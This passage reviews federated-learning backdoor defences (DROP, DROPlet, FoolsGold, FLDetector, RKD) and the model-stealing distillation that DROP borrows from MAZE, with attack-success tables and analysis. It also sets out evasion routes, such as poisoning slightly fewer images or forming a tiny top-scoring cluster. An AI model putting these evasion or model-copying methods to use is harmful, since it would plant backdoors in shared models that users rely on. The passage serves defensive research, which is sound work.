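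There is still a case for tracking, because at a 7.4% chance per round, a server without records would average only malicious updates in about 15 rounds of a 200-round run. If clustering separated honest and malicious clients perfectly, it would flag an honest CIFAR-10 client in about 6% of its rounds and a malicious one in about 90%. With $p=2$ and $r=1$, the honest client's score would keep returning to zero, while the malicious client's would rise by about 1.7 per round.

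Syros and colleagues expect this to work as long as fewer than half of all clients are malicious, but that depends on $p$ and $r$. As the malicious share approaches one half, even perfect clustering would flag honest clients in nearly half of their rounds. With $p=2$ and $r=1$, honest clients' scores would then rise steadily too. To tolerate malicious shares close to one half, the reward must be at least as large as the penalty.

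The stricter rule may also leave the server with no updates to average in the rounds that tracking is meant for, because clustering flags the honest clients and the malicious clients have positive scores from earlier rounds. The pseudocode has no step for this. The server could keep the previous shared model and wait for the next round, which would at least be safe.

### What DROPlet stops

The following table gives attack success rates on IID data, with no defence and with DROPlet. The CIFAR-10 test with 40% malicious clients used a higher learning rate and larger batches than the other CIFAR-10 tests.

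| Dataset | Malicious clients | Data poisoning rate | No defence | DROPlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 1.25% | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 2.5% | 96.6% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 5% | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 2.5% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 20% | 1.25% | 94.6% | 15.96% |
| CINIC-10 | 20% | 2.5% | 98.65% | 0.48% |
| CINIC-10 | 40% | 2.5% | 99.6% | 99.73% |
| EMNIST | 20% | 1.25% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
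| EMNIST | 20% | 2.5% | 97.75% | 1.0% |
| EMNIST | 40% | 2.5% | 100% | 0.75% |

DROPlet does better than most of the usual defences here, with little loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, its main-task accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the undefended model's at all three poisoning rates. If DROPlet wrongly excluded many honest clients, this hardly affected accuracy, probably because IID clients are interchangeable. The CIFAR-10 result with 40% malicious clients is also indirect evidence that tracking helps, since malicious majorities were likely in that test.

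On CIFAR-10, attack success against DROPlet jumps from 0.1% to 91.3% at the lowest poisoning rate. Each client holds about 1,000 images, so the attacker reaches that rate by poisoning only about a dozen fewer of them. An attacker who knows that the server uses DROPlet can therefore evade it easily, as Syros and colleagues acknowledge.

A feedback effect may explain why the outcomes are so close to all or nothing. Poisoned images produce large gradients that help clustering find the malicious clients, but only until the shared model learns the backdoor. After that, the model fits those images well, so malicious updates look even more like honest ones. Keeping the backdoor out in the early rounds therefore makes later defence easier, and a defence that misses it early may never detect it.

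Tracking cannot make up for the failure at 1.25%, because the score depends only on the flags. A malicious client that clustering never flags keeps a score of zero, however many rounds it takes part in. DROP flags at least one client in every round, so in practice malicious clients will get some flags by chance. But if they get them no more often than honest clients, their scores will follow the same pattern, and any rule strict enough to exclude them would exclude honest clients too. Tracking can, however, strengthen a weak signal. If clustering flagged malicious clients in 40% of their rounds and honest ones in 25%, scores with $p=2$ and $r=1$ would eventually separate them, although a flag in a single round would not be conclusive.

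The 99.73% on CINIC-10 needs another explanation, since DROPlet stopped an attack with the same poisoning rate when only 20% of clients were malicious. It may be a copying error, because FLTrust has exactly the same accuracy (74.65%) and attack success in the same test. However, Syros and colleagues treat it as a real failure against a large number of malicious clients.

If the figure is right, the records may have built up too slowly. A CINIC-10 client takes part in one round in five on average, so after five rounds about a third of the clients have no record. On CIFAR-10, where clients take part in every other round, only 3% have none. The chance that malicious clients are the majority in at least one of those five rounds is about 30%. They could plant the backdoor in such a round before there were enough records for tracking to be useful, and the feedback effect would then hide them.

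Non-IID data cause a more general failure. On EMNIST, with 20% of clients malicious and a poisoning rate of 1.25%, the attack success rate against DROPlet rose from 1.5% on IID data to 86.0% at α = 100, where clients still have nearly the same mix of classes, and to 93.0% at α = 1. On CIFAR-10 it was above 90% at every level of heterogeneity. Clustering appears to need very uniform honest clients to detect a stealthy backdoor, and few real federations will have clients that uniform.

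### Other ways to use a client's history

DROP's score keeps only the yes-or-no results of clustering and discards the updates. FoolsGold, one of the defences that DROPlet outperformed, keeps a running sum of each client's updates. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, designed it against an attacker who joins under many false identities, called sybils. The sybils push the model in the same direction, but the random choice of training examples partly hides this in any one round. If each update contains the same small push plus independent noise, after $T$ rounds the summed push has grown by a factor of $T$ and the noise by only $\sqrt{T}$, so after 100 rounds the ratio of push to noise is ten times what it was in a single round.

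FoolsGold measures the cosine similarity between these sums, which is high when they point in similar directions, and reduces the weight of clients whose sums are too alike. This is nearly the reverse of DROP's clustering, in which clients are suspect if they differ from the majority. An honest client can resemble the sybils by accident, for instance because it holds data from the class they are attacking. The server therefore reduces each client's measured similarity to any client that looks more suspicious.

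Fung and colleagues used five sybils on MNIST to test whether comparing clients' updates over past rounds helps. The sybils had poisoned 80% of their data and trained on one example at a time, which made their updates very noisy. The attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared only the current round's updates, but failed when it compared each client's updates summed over rounds. This attack was much more conspicuous than those in the DROP experiments, where FoolsGold did little to stop the backdoor on CIFAR-10. On IID data, honest clients also push the model in a common direction because they are all learning the same task. A client with very few poisoned images does the same, so its summed updates may look much like theirs.

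An attacker can also exploit the memory. Fung and colleagues describe sybils that track how similar their own sums are and send poison only when the similarity is low enough. This reduces their influence, so the attacker needs more of them. At a very cautious setting, the attack required at least ten sybils for each honest client that held the targeted class. A lone attacker doesn't need this tactic because there is no other malicious client for it to resemble.

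In FLDetector, the server predicts each client's next update from the client's earlier updates and the change in the shared model since then, and flags clients whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction. This works well against attackers who make up new parameters each round. A client that runs the prescribed training on slightly poisoned data should be much harder to catch, because its updates come from training on a fixed dataset and are as predictable as any other client's.

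Like DROP, several recent schemes keep a reputation for each client, but they use it differently to make decisions. *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (2026), which deals with clients whose radio signals combine in transmission, compares each reputation with the median of all clients. The server removes any client more than one median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) below it. This avoids a fixed threshold, but by definition half of all clients lie further than that from the median. If reputations are spread evenly above and below it, the rule removes about a quarter of the clients even when all of them are honest. It avoids this only if honest clients' reputations bunch together at the top.

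In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server judges each round as a whole. Every client starts with a reputation of 1. If the shared model gets worse, the server multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in that round by a number below 1. After a good round, it multiplies their reputations by a number slightly above 1, capping them at 1. Clients with low reputations are less likely to be chosen again. Honest clients who share a round with an attacker lose reputation, but recover it in later rounds. A quiet backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on clean data, so checking clean performance would give the server no reason to penalise anyone.

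*FLARE* (2025; unrelated to the defence of the same name that Syros and colleagues tested) addresses clients that alternate between good and bad behaviour. It lets reputations decay and reduces the influence of doubtful clients instead of excluding them. DROP's floor at zero offers some protection against the same tactic, but a malicious client can still clear its record by behaving well for long enough.

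Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, measured how much memory adds to a defence. They trained a network intrusion detector with ten clients, two of them malicious, on strongly non-IID data. In each round, the server compared the clients' models with one it had trained on trusted, clean data. The attack succeeded 49.0% of the time without memory and 38.8% when the server also took each client's past scores into account. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviations across the six runs were 25 to 28 points. Attack success fell to 12.0% when the server could test the models on inputs containing the attacker's trigger, which a real server would not know.

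## DROP, second part: distilling a cleaned model from the remaining clients

At low data poisoning rates, some of the client models that pass clustering and tracking still carry the backdoor. DROP therefore trains a student every few rounds to reproduce the remaining models' outputs, and sends it out as the new shared model instead of their average. DROP does not use the student to score updates, and the distillation does not affect the clusters or the penalty scores.

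FedDF and FedRAD distil in much the same way as DROP, but they need unlabelled images. Syros and colleagues assume that the server has only a small set of clean samples, the seed data, and has to generate the rest. They took their technique from research on model stealing.

### Copying a model without its training data

Many companies sell access to a model without releasing its parameters. A customer sends an image and gets back a probability for each class. In a model-stealing attack, the customer uses these probabilities to train a copy of the model. Suitable images are hard to find because the company's training data are private. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) showed that an attacker can make the images with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures.

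The generator $G$ and the copy $C$ train against each other. The generator turns a random vector $z$ into an image $x=G(z)$, and the attacker runs this image through both the copy and the target model $T$. The copy's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The generator's loss is the same divergence with its sign reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = -D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big).$$

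The generator thus moves towards images that the copy gets wrong, and the copy then learns to get them right. In each cycle, the copy also retrains on stored images from earlier cycles so that it doesn't forget them. This replay raised the copy's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

To improve the generator, the attacker must know how the loss would change if the image changed slightly. Working this out exactly requires the target's parameters, which the attacker cannot see. MAZE estimates it instead, by moving the image a small distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$ and querying the target again:

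$$\hat\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_G = \frac{d\,\big(\mathcal{L}_G(x+\epsilon u)-\mathcal{L}_G(x)\big)}{\epsilon}\,u ,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. One direction gives a very rough estimate, so MAZE averages ten. This is expensive. At the default settings, each cycle takes 2,048 queries, and 1,408 of them go towards improving the generator rather than the copy.

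Kariyappa and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 30 million queries, using generated images and no real ones. The original was 92.26% accurate and the copy was 89.85% accurate. When they sent random noise instead, the copy did no better than guessing.

A few real images make the attack much cheaper. In a variant called MAZE-PD (for partial data), the attacker has 100 of the target's training images. It adds a critic, a third network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator's loss becomes

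$$\mathcal{L}_G = -D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big)-\lambda D(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the critic's score, which is higher for more realistic images, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. On CIFAR-10 this cut the number of queries needed to reach 90% of the target's accuracy from 30 million to 10 million.

### From one target to many teachers

In DROP, the server plays the attacker's part and copies its own clients. It starts the generator from the seed data, so that the generated images resemble those in the task. It runs each batch of these images through every remaining client model and averages the logits,

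$$\bar z(x)=\frac{1}{|C_b|}\sum_{c\in C_b} f(x;w_c),$$

where $C_b$ is the set of clients that passed the screening and $f(x;w_c)$ stands for the logits of client $c$'s model. The student, with parameters $w_s$, trains on the same images to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert \bar z(x)-f(x;w_s)\big\rVert_1 .$$

This L1 loss adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of logits. The averaged logits also guide the generator as it produces a new batch of images, and the cycle repeats until the server uses up its query budget.

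The server holds the teachers' parameters, so it can calculate the generator's gradient exactly by backpropagating through the client models. At MAZE's default settings, a generator step would then need one query per image instead of eleven, and the same budget would cover more than two and a half times as many cycles. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave MAZE exact gradients, the copy's accuracy rose by 3.8% on average at reduced budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, and hardly at all at 30 million. DROP's budgets of 4 and 5 million queries fall within the reduced range.

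The L1 loss comes from *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), another study of model stealing, which found that it gave more accurate copies than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As the copy approaches the target, the divergence's gradient with respect to the image becomes very small, which gives the generator little to learn from. Suppose the teachers' average logits for plane, horse and ship are (6, 1, 0) and the student's are (5, 1, 0). The probabilities for plane are then 99.1% and 97.6%, so the gradient of the divergence with respect to the student's plane logit is only −0.015. The gradient of the L1 loss is −1 until the two logits match.

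DROP averages the teachers' logits before applying the L1 loss, so the student moves towards their mean and the loss does not protect it against extreme teachers. If the student instead minimised its L1 distance from each teacher separately, it would move towards their median, as in FedRAD.

A generator trained to produce disagreement between teacher and student is risky here because it tends to find the trigger. Hong and colleagues tested three distillation methods that use none of the original training data against ten kinds of trigger. Depending on the method, three to eight of the triggers still worked more than 90% of the time in the student. A backdoor also passed to the student through images from outside the task that contained no trigger.

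DROP has two safeguards against this. The seed data pull the generator towards ordinary pictures, and the averaged logits include those of honest clients. In the ten-client example, the average for a plane with the patch is (4.8, 2.4, 0). A clean student that returns (6, 1, 0) differs from this average by 2.6 in total, so the generator still gets a small reward for producing the patch. But a student that learns to match the average keeps answering "plane".

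The second safeguard assumes that the honest clients' models are clean, but these clients start each round from the shared model. If that model already has a backdoor, a few passes over clean data may not remove it. If all ten models return (0, 8, 0) for the patched plane, a clean student's output differs from theirs by 13. The generator then gets a much larger reward for producing the patch, and a student that learns to match the models learns the backdoor.

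### What the student starts from

A student that starts from a poisoned average may keep the backdoor, so the source of its initial weights matters, but Syros and colleagues do not state it. Their pseudocode passes the averaged model to the distillation step, which could mean that the student starts from that model's weights or only that it copies the architecture. MAZE starts its copies from random weights, and DROP may do the same. The README for DROP's published code doesn't specify the starting weights either.

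The appendix gives more detail on the other settings. On CIFAR-10, the server distils every five rounds with a budget of 5 million queries, and on EMNIST every 40 rounds with 4 million, although the pseudocode has it distil every round. The appendix does not give these settings for CINIC-10, or the number of seed samples for any dataset. Syros and colleagues say only that the seed set is typically no larger than one client's data. On CIFAR-10, that limit would be about 1,000 images, ten times what MAZE-PD used.

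The results suggest that DROP's student starts from random weights. With 20% of clients malicious and a 1.25% poisoning rate, the shared CIFAR-10 model was 76.05% accurate under DROP and 87.49% under DROPlet. A student that started as the 87% model would probably not lose that much accuracy by learning to imitate the models that went into it, though one trained from scratch might well. DROP kept 87% of DROPlet's accuracy with 5 million queries, and MAZE-PD needed 10 million to reach 90% of its target's accuracy on the same dataset. This is only indirect evidence, because training on poor artificial images could also damage a good model, and might remove its backdoor too.

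Syros and colleagues leave several rounds between distillations so that ordinary training can restore some of the lost accuracy. In those rounds DROP is the same as DROPlet, so the backdoor could return. Yet on CIFAR-10 attack success stayed close to zero for all 200 rounds. Four rounds between distillations may be too few for a dozen poisoned images per malicious client to have much effect. Distillation may also make clustering more effective for a while, because poisoned images produce large gradients again once the model has lost the backdoor.

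### Ten settings in which the attack works

A defence that works when clients train with one learning rate may fail with another. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and a poisoning rate of 1.25%, Syros and colleagues found ten combinations of learning rate, batch size and local passes in which the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time without a defence and accuracy was at least 80%. They then tested DROP on all ten.

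| Learning rate | Batch size | Local passes | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 128 | 2 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 256 | 2 | 95.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.025 | 256 | 5 | 94.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | 64 | 2 | 93.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.025 | 128 | 2 | 92.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.025 | 256 | 2 | 91.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 256 | 2 | 91.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 2 | 89.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 5 | 86.6% | 0.8% |
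| 0.01 | 256 | 10 | 85.6% | 5.5% |

Attack success under DROP averaged 1.93% and never exceeded 5.5%. None of the seven older defences worked in all ten settings. FLAME did reasonably well in some settings but failed at low learning rates.

Seven of the ten settings use only two local passes. Syros and colleagues suggest that short training leaves malicious and honest models more alike, while longer training fits each model more closely to its client's data and dilutes the backdoor when the server averages the models. They also suggest that large batches help the attacker by making updates less variable. The only setting with a batch size of 64 has the lowest learning rate, 0.01.

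The small differences between DROP's results probably mean little. The two highest, 5.5% and 2.8%, come from settings with at least five local passes, which give clients more training between distillations, but the 0.8% in the second-to-last row also comes from five passes. Results also vary from run to run. Syros and colleagues report the undefended attack success for the 0.01, 64 and 2 setting as 93.9% in one table and 85.5% in another, with the same poisoning rate and share of malicious clients.

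They repeated the search on EMNIST and found that the attack succeeded over a wider range of settings. They list ten in which it worked at least 96% of the time, but tested DROP in only two of these.

### Against BadNets, Neurotoxin and Chameleon

The plain patch attack in these tests is called BadNets. Syros and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to make a backdoor last. Neurotoxin mainly alters parameters that honest clients hardly change, so their later updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor. Chameleon trains the model to represent poisoned images much like genuine images of the target class, which also makes the backdoor harder to remove.

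The table gives attack success rates on IID data when 20% of clients are malicious. Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time in each of these tests.

| Attack | Dataset | DROPlet, 1.25% poisoning | DROP, 1.25% | DROPlet, 2.5% | DROP, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| BadNets | CINIC-10 | 15.96% | 1.22% | 0.48% | 1.44% |
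| BadNets | EMNIST | 1.5% | 0.75% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Neurotoxin | CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Neurotoxin | CINIC-10 | 97.0% | 1.2% | 0.69% | 1.02% |
| Neurotoxin | EMNIST | 2.25% | 0.75% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Chameleon | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Chameleon | CINIC-10 | 0.79% | 1.48% | 0.72% | 1.87% |
| Chameleon | EMNIST | 1.25% | 1.0% | 1.25% | 1.0% |

Syros and colleagues tested a 5% poisoning rate only on CIFAR-10, where both versions kept all three attacks below 2%. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for BadNets on CIFAR-10 (1.5% and 1.2% at the two lower rates) than its tables do. The figures here are from the tables.

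Comparing DROPlet with DROP shows the effect of distillation. In five of the 18 comparisons, the attack succeeded almost 90% of the time or more under DROPlet, but 1.3% of the time or less under DROP. Distillation also reduced attack success on CINIC-10 from 99.73% to 2.36% when 40% of clients were malicious and the poisoning rate was 2.5%. In the equivalent tests on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, DROPlet stopped the attack without distillation.

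Where DROPlet works on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, adding distillation slightly raises attack success. Ordinary mistakes, rather than the backdoor, could explain this. A model that misclassifies a quarter of its images, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would label nearly 3% of planes as horses, with or without a patch. Ordinary mistakes could therefore produce attack success rates of 1% or 2%, and the student makes more mistakes than the averaged model does.

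Syros and colleagues did not test distillation alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would work without the screening. At low poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, the screening evidently misses many malicious updates, so most of the protection there comes from distillation. At higher rates, clustering may be excluding teachers that would otherwise corrupt the student.

Syros and colleagues also say that DROP removes backdoors that persist long after the attacker has left, but they do not test what happens after an attack stops, because the same clients remain malicious throughout training in their threat model. Their results show that DROP can resist Neurotoxin and Chameleon while the attack continues, which is arguably harder.

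### The failure on non-IID data

All of these results are for IID data. For the next table, Syros and colleagues varied the mix of classes between clients, using BadNets with 20% of clients malicious and a poisoning rate of 1.25%.

| Dataset | Defence | IID | α = 100 | α = 10 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 85.5% | 95.3% | 86.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | DROPlet | 91.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
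| CIFAR-10 | DROP | 1.3% | 80.6% | 93.0% | 88.7% |
| EMNIST | None | 94.75% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| EMNIST | DROPlet | 1.5% | 86.0% | 91.75% | 93.0% |
| EMNIST | DROP | 0.75% | 1.75% | 4.75% | 16.5% |

On CIFAR-10, DROP gave almost no protection when the data were non-IID, and at α = 10 the attack succeeded more often with DROP than with no defence. Some older methods did much better. FLARE held attack success to 15.4% at α = 100, and FLIP held it to 25.4% at α = 10, although FLIP's results fluctuated widely between rounds. On EMNIST, distillation made a large difference at every α. DROP was clearly the best defence at α = 10, but FLAME (13.5%) and FLIP (14.75%) were slightly ahead at α = 1.

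Syros and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. Uneven data make honest updates differ from one another, so it is harder to tell which differences come from an attack. CIFAR-10 is also a harder task than EMNIST, with more variety within each class, which they believe makes malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

Both reasons concern detection, which had already failed on IID data. Under DROPlet, the attack succeeded 91.3% of the time on IID CIFAR-10, yet distillation still brought that down to 1.3%. On EMNIST at α = 10, DROPlet failed just as badly, and distillation again removed most of the backdoor. The difficulty of spotting malicious updates therefore explains at best part of why distillation stopped working on non-IID CIFAR-10.

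The jump at α = 100 is especially puzzling. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so each of the 50 clients has about 100 on average. With α = 100, a client's count for a class typically differs from this average by about 10. Dealing out the images at random, which is the usual way to create IID data, gives the same typical difference:

$$\sqrt{5000\times\tfrac{1}{50}\times\tfrac{49}{50}}\approx 9.9 .$$

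Clients at α = 100 are therefore hardly more varied than IID clients, yet attack success rose from 1.3% to 80.6%. The two tests may have differed in some other detail of the set-up, or the IID test may have been close to a point where attack success rises sharply. Syros and colleagues give one figure per test, without the spread over repeated runs that would help to decide between these explanations.

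Another possible explanation is that too many poisoned models remain among the teachers. A CIFAR-10 round has five malicious clients out of 25 on average. If clustering wrongly flags eight honest clients and no malicious ones, the malicious share of the teachers rises from 20% to 29%. With the logits from the ten-client example, the average for a patched plane favours "horse" once the malicious share passes 38%. An average round would reach that point only if clustering discarded twelve honest clients, the most it can, and no malicious ones. Tracking could push the share higher by excluding honest clients with unusual data. But malicious clients who send ordinary-sized logits would rarely outvote the honest ones unless the screening failed badly.

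They would not need to if the honest models had picked up the backdoor from the shared model. Suppose a distillation removes only part of the backdoor, which then grows back over the next four rounds. At the next distillation, the honest teachers also have the backdoor, so the average favours "horse" and the generator gets a large reward for producing the trigger. The student then learns the backdoor and passes it on to every client. This cycle would explain why DROP's results on CIFAR-10 are nearly all below 6% or above 80%.

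The explanation would also have to account for EMNIST, where the backdoor mostly did not return over 40 rounds. The quality of the generated images may be part of the reason. Handwritten characters are much easier to imitate than photographs, and DROP lost hardly any accuracy on IID EMNIST, so the student was probably learning from realistic inputs. On CIFAR-10, more of the generated images may be unlike any real photograph, and Hong and colleagues found that backdoors can pass through such images even when the images contain no trigger.

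Measuring attack success just before and after each distillation would help separate these explanations. Syros and colleagues report that attack success fluctuates on non-IID CIFAR-10, but not whether the fluctuations follow the five-round cycle. If it falls after each distillation and then climbs, the student is clean and the backdoor is getting back in through the screening, so distilling more often might help. If it is still high right after a distillation, the student is getting the backdoor from its teachers or its starting weights, and distilling more often would not remove it.

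## RKD: choosing trustworthy teachers before distilling

DROP relies on distillation to remove the backdoors that its screening misses, but this mostly failed on non-IID photographs. RKD (robust knowledge distillation), which Alharbi and colleagues presented at SaTML in 2025, chooses its teachers more carefully. The server screens the client models twice and distils only from those that pass both times. In tests on very uneven data, RKD kept backdoors out even when most clients were malicious. But those clients had poisoned half of their data, so they were probably much easier to detect than the ones DROP faced.

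### One number per client

The server sends out the shared model $w_t$, and client $k$ trains it and returns $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then gives each client a score, the cosine similarity between the returned model and the shared one:

$$s_k=\frac{w_{t+1}^k\cdot w_t}{\lVert w_{t+1}^k\rVert\,\lVert w_t\rVert}.$$

The score equals 1 when the two lists of parameters point in the same direction. Alharbi and colleagues reduce each model to a single number because clustering full models, which have millions of dimensions, is slow and unreliable. They expect malicious updates to point in an unusual direction and therefore score lower.

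The score barely reflects the direction of an update, because RKD compares whole models and every client's model consists mostly of the shared model it started from. Suppose the shared model has only two parameters, (10, 0). If one client returns (10, 0.5) and another returns (10, −0.5), they have moved in opposite directions, but both score 0.9988. A client that moves twice as far and returns (10, 1) scores 0.9950, and one that returns the model unchanged scores 1.

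More generally, let $u_k$ be the part of client $k$'s change that lies at right angles to $w_t$. For small changes,

$$s_k\approx 1-\frac{\lVert u_k\rVert^2}{2\lVert w_t\rVert^2}.$$

In a network with millions of parameters, most of a client's change usually lies at right angles to the model's parameter vector, so the score mainly measures the size of that change. Clients that train on many poisoned images probably make larger changes because they are learning an extra task, which would explain how the score can be used to detect them. But honest clients also make larger changes if their data is unusual, or if they have more data and so take more training steps.

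### Grouping the scores with HDBSCAN

RKD groups the scores with HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise), an algorithm that finds clusters of closely spaced points. Imagine the scores as points on a line, with neighbours linked if they are less than a certain distance apart. If that distance is large enough, all the points form one group. As it shrinks, the links break at the widest gaps first. When a group splits into two parts with at least $Q$ members each, they become new clusters. If one part has fewer than $Q$ members, its points drop out of the group. HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that last over the widest range of distances and labels all other points as noise. It also treats points in sparse areas as further apart than they are, so that a few stray points cannot join two clusters.

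The server treats the cluster with the highest mean score as benign, whatever its size, and flags the rest. Unlike DROP, which trusts the larger of its two clusters, RKD can in principle cope with a malicious majority, as long as the honest models stay closer to the shared model than the malicious ones.

HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters automatically, but the result depends heavily on its settings. Syros and colleagues rejected it for DROP because it needs careful tuning. *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks*, a doctoral thesis by Alharbi (2025), gives an example from an earlier defence with 30 clients. With fewer than 12 attackers, a minimum cluster size of 18 to 24 worked well, but with 15 or 18 attackers, a minimum of 9 to 12 worked better. The best setting therefore depends on the number of attackers, which is unknown in a real deployment.

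By default, the usual software for HDBSCAN also won't put all the points into a single cluster. Unless RKD changes that setting, it will flag some honest clients even when nobody is attacking, as DROP does.

### From the benign cluster to the next shared model

The second screening looks at the full parameters. The server takes the median of each parameter across the benign cluster and measures how far each model lies from this median model, adding up the absolute differences. It keeps the models whose distance is at most

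$$\epsilon=\mu_d+\kappa\,\sigma_d ,$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances and $\kappa$ sets how strict the test is. The median limits the effect of a few extreme models, but the test is weak in small clusters. In a cluster of two, the median lies halfway between the models, so both are equally far from it and both pass. With $\kappa=2$, no cluster of five or fewer can lose a member, because one extreme distance also raises the mean and the standard deviation.

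The models that remain become the teachers. The server then distils them much as in FedDF, starting the student from the teachers' average and training it on unlabelled images from the clients' task.

The server uses a running mean of the student's weights as the next shared model, rather than the final student. It starts this mean with the student's initial weights and adds the current weights after each pass over the images. Such averaging often improves performance on new data, and Alharbi and colleagues argue that it also makes the model less sensitive to small malicious changes. After $E$ passes, however, the initial weights make up $1/(E+1)$ of the result, or one fifth after four passes. If a poisoned model passes both screenings, it contributes to the average that sets these initial weights, and that share enters the next shared model regardless of what the student learns.

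### What flagged clients receive

RKD does not send the new shared model to clients it has flagged. This mainly counters attackers who adapt their trigger to the current model, because they no longer receive it. In one version of the paper by Alharbi and colleagues, flagged clients train from the previous shared model, while in the other they continue from their own local model until the server classes them as benign again.

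Either way, the shared model keeps changing without their updates, and the server still scores them by their closeness to it. Suppose an excluded client continues training from its own model, and each round moves it in a direction unrelated to the last. The squared distance between the two models then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and so does the gap between the client's score and 1. A client that would normally score 0.999 falls to about 0.99 after ten rounds, and lower still once the shared model's own movement is included. Clients that receive each new model, by contrast, are never more than one round of training away from it.

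This makes a correct flag very effective, because a malicious client caught once will find it hard to return. But an honest client flagged by mistake will find it just as hard. Such a client probably has unusual data, so training alone moves its model further from everyone else's. The shared model never learns from that data, and the client never gets the model it joined the federation to get. DROP's penalty scores fall after every round without a flag, whereas an excluded RKD client becomes more likely to be flagged again the longer it stays out.

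Malicious clients could also get around exclusion by working together, which Alharbi and colleagues allow. A single malicious client that the server still trusts can pass the current model to all the others, which could then train from it and score as if the server had never excluded them.

As an alternative, the server can send flagged clients the new model with a little random noise. This hides the flagging and lets honest clients flagged by mistake recover, since they start each round with nearly the same model as everyone else. Accuracy was nearly the same as with exclusion. But the noise is so small that it can hardly hinder an attacker. In the version of the paper with two strategies, Alharbi and colleagues give the whole noise vector a length of about 0.0001. Their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, so each one changes by about 0.00000003, and a trigger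 that works on the altered model will almost certainly work on the real one.

### Closeness to a model that may be poisoned

RKD's definition of a benign client depends on the shared model being clean. In the first round that model is untrained, so being close to it doesn't show that a client is benign.

The bigger problem is that if a backdoor gets into the global model, RKD is vulnerable to the same feedback effect as DROP's clustering. Malicious clients then have little left to learn from their poisoned images, so their models change no more than those of honest clients and score just as well.

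A malicious client can also raise its score deliberately by changing the shared model less. Every client starts from that model, so an attacker can return it with only a small step towards the backdoor and score almost exactly 1. If two malicious clients do this and form the top cluster on their own, the server flags all the honest clients and distils from those two. Each step is small, but no honest models dilute it, and the attackers can take another step in the next round.

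In an appendix, Alharbi and colleagues tested a related attack in which the attackers could see every honest update. One malicious client shifted the average of all the models to a point of its choosing, and a second submitted that average as its own update. The second client received a perfect score of 1 and joined the benign cluster, and together the two steered the shared model. When the attackers had to estimate the honest updates instead, RKD withstood the attack, while plain federated averaging lost a lot of accuracy.

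They call the first scenario unrealistic because no client can see the others' updates. But the attack needs that knowledge only if the server compares clients with the average of the current round's models. In the published algorithm, the server compares clients with the shared model it sent out, which every client it trusts already has.

### A minimum cluster size of two

The attack by two clients would be impossible if clusters had to be larger. RKD sets the minimum size in round $r$, counting from zero, by the formula

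$$Q=\max\big(2,\;\lceil 0.2N-r\rceil\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of clients. Alharbi explains that honest models differ a lot in the early rounds, so a large minimum avoids splitting them up. Later they become more alike, and a small minimum makes it easier to isolate a few unusual models.

With the 30 clients in the experiments, the minimum $Q$ starts at 6 in round 0, falls by 1 each round until it reaches 2 in round 4, and stays there for the rest of the run. The tests of the A3FL attack lasted 100 rounds, so $Q$ was 2 in 96 of those rounds. How many rounds $Q$ takes to reach 2 depends only on the number of clients, not on how quickly their models become alike. With 500 clients, $Q$ would start at 100 and take 98 rounds to reach 2.

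A minimum cluster size of 2 is risky because the server selects the cluster with the highest mean score, regardless of its size. Suppose two clients score about 0.9995, six score about 0.996 and two score about 0.990. If the top two form a cluster, the server selects it and flags the other eight clients. A minimum of 3 would prevent the pair from forming a cluster.

Alharbi and colleagues found the same danger when they tested different minimums on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious. With the minimum fixed at 2, accuracy was high but so was attack success, because small groups of malicious models could dominate the benign cluster. The formula kept accuracy high and attack success low. But they plot this test over 60 rounds, and the two versions differ only in the first four, because the formula also gives 2 after that.

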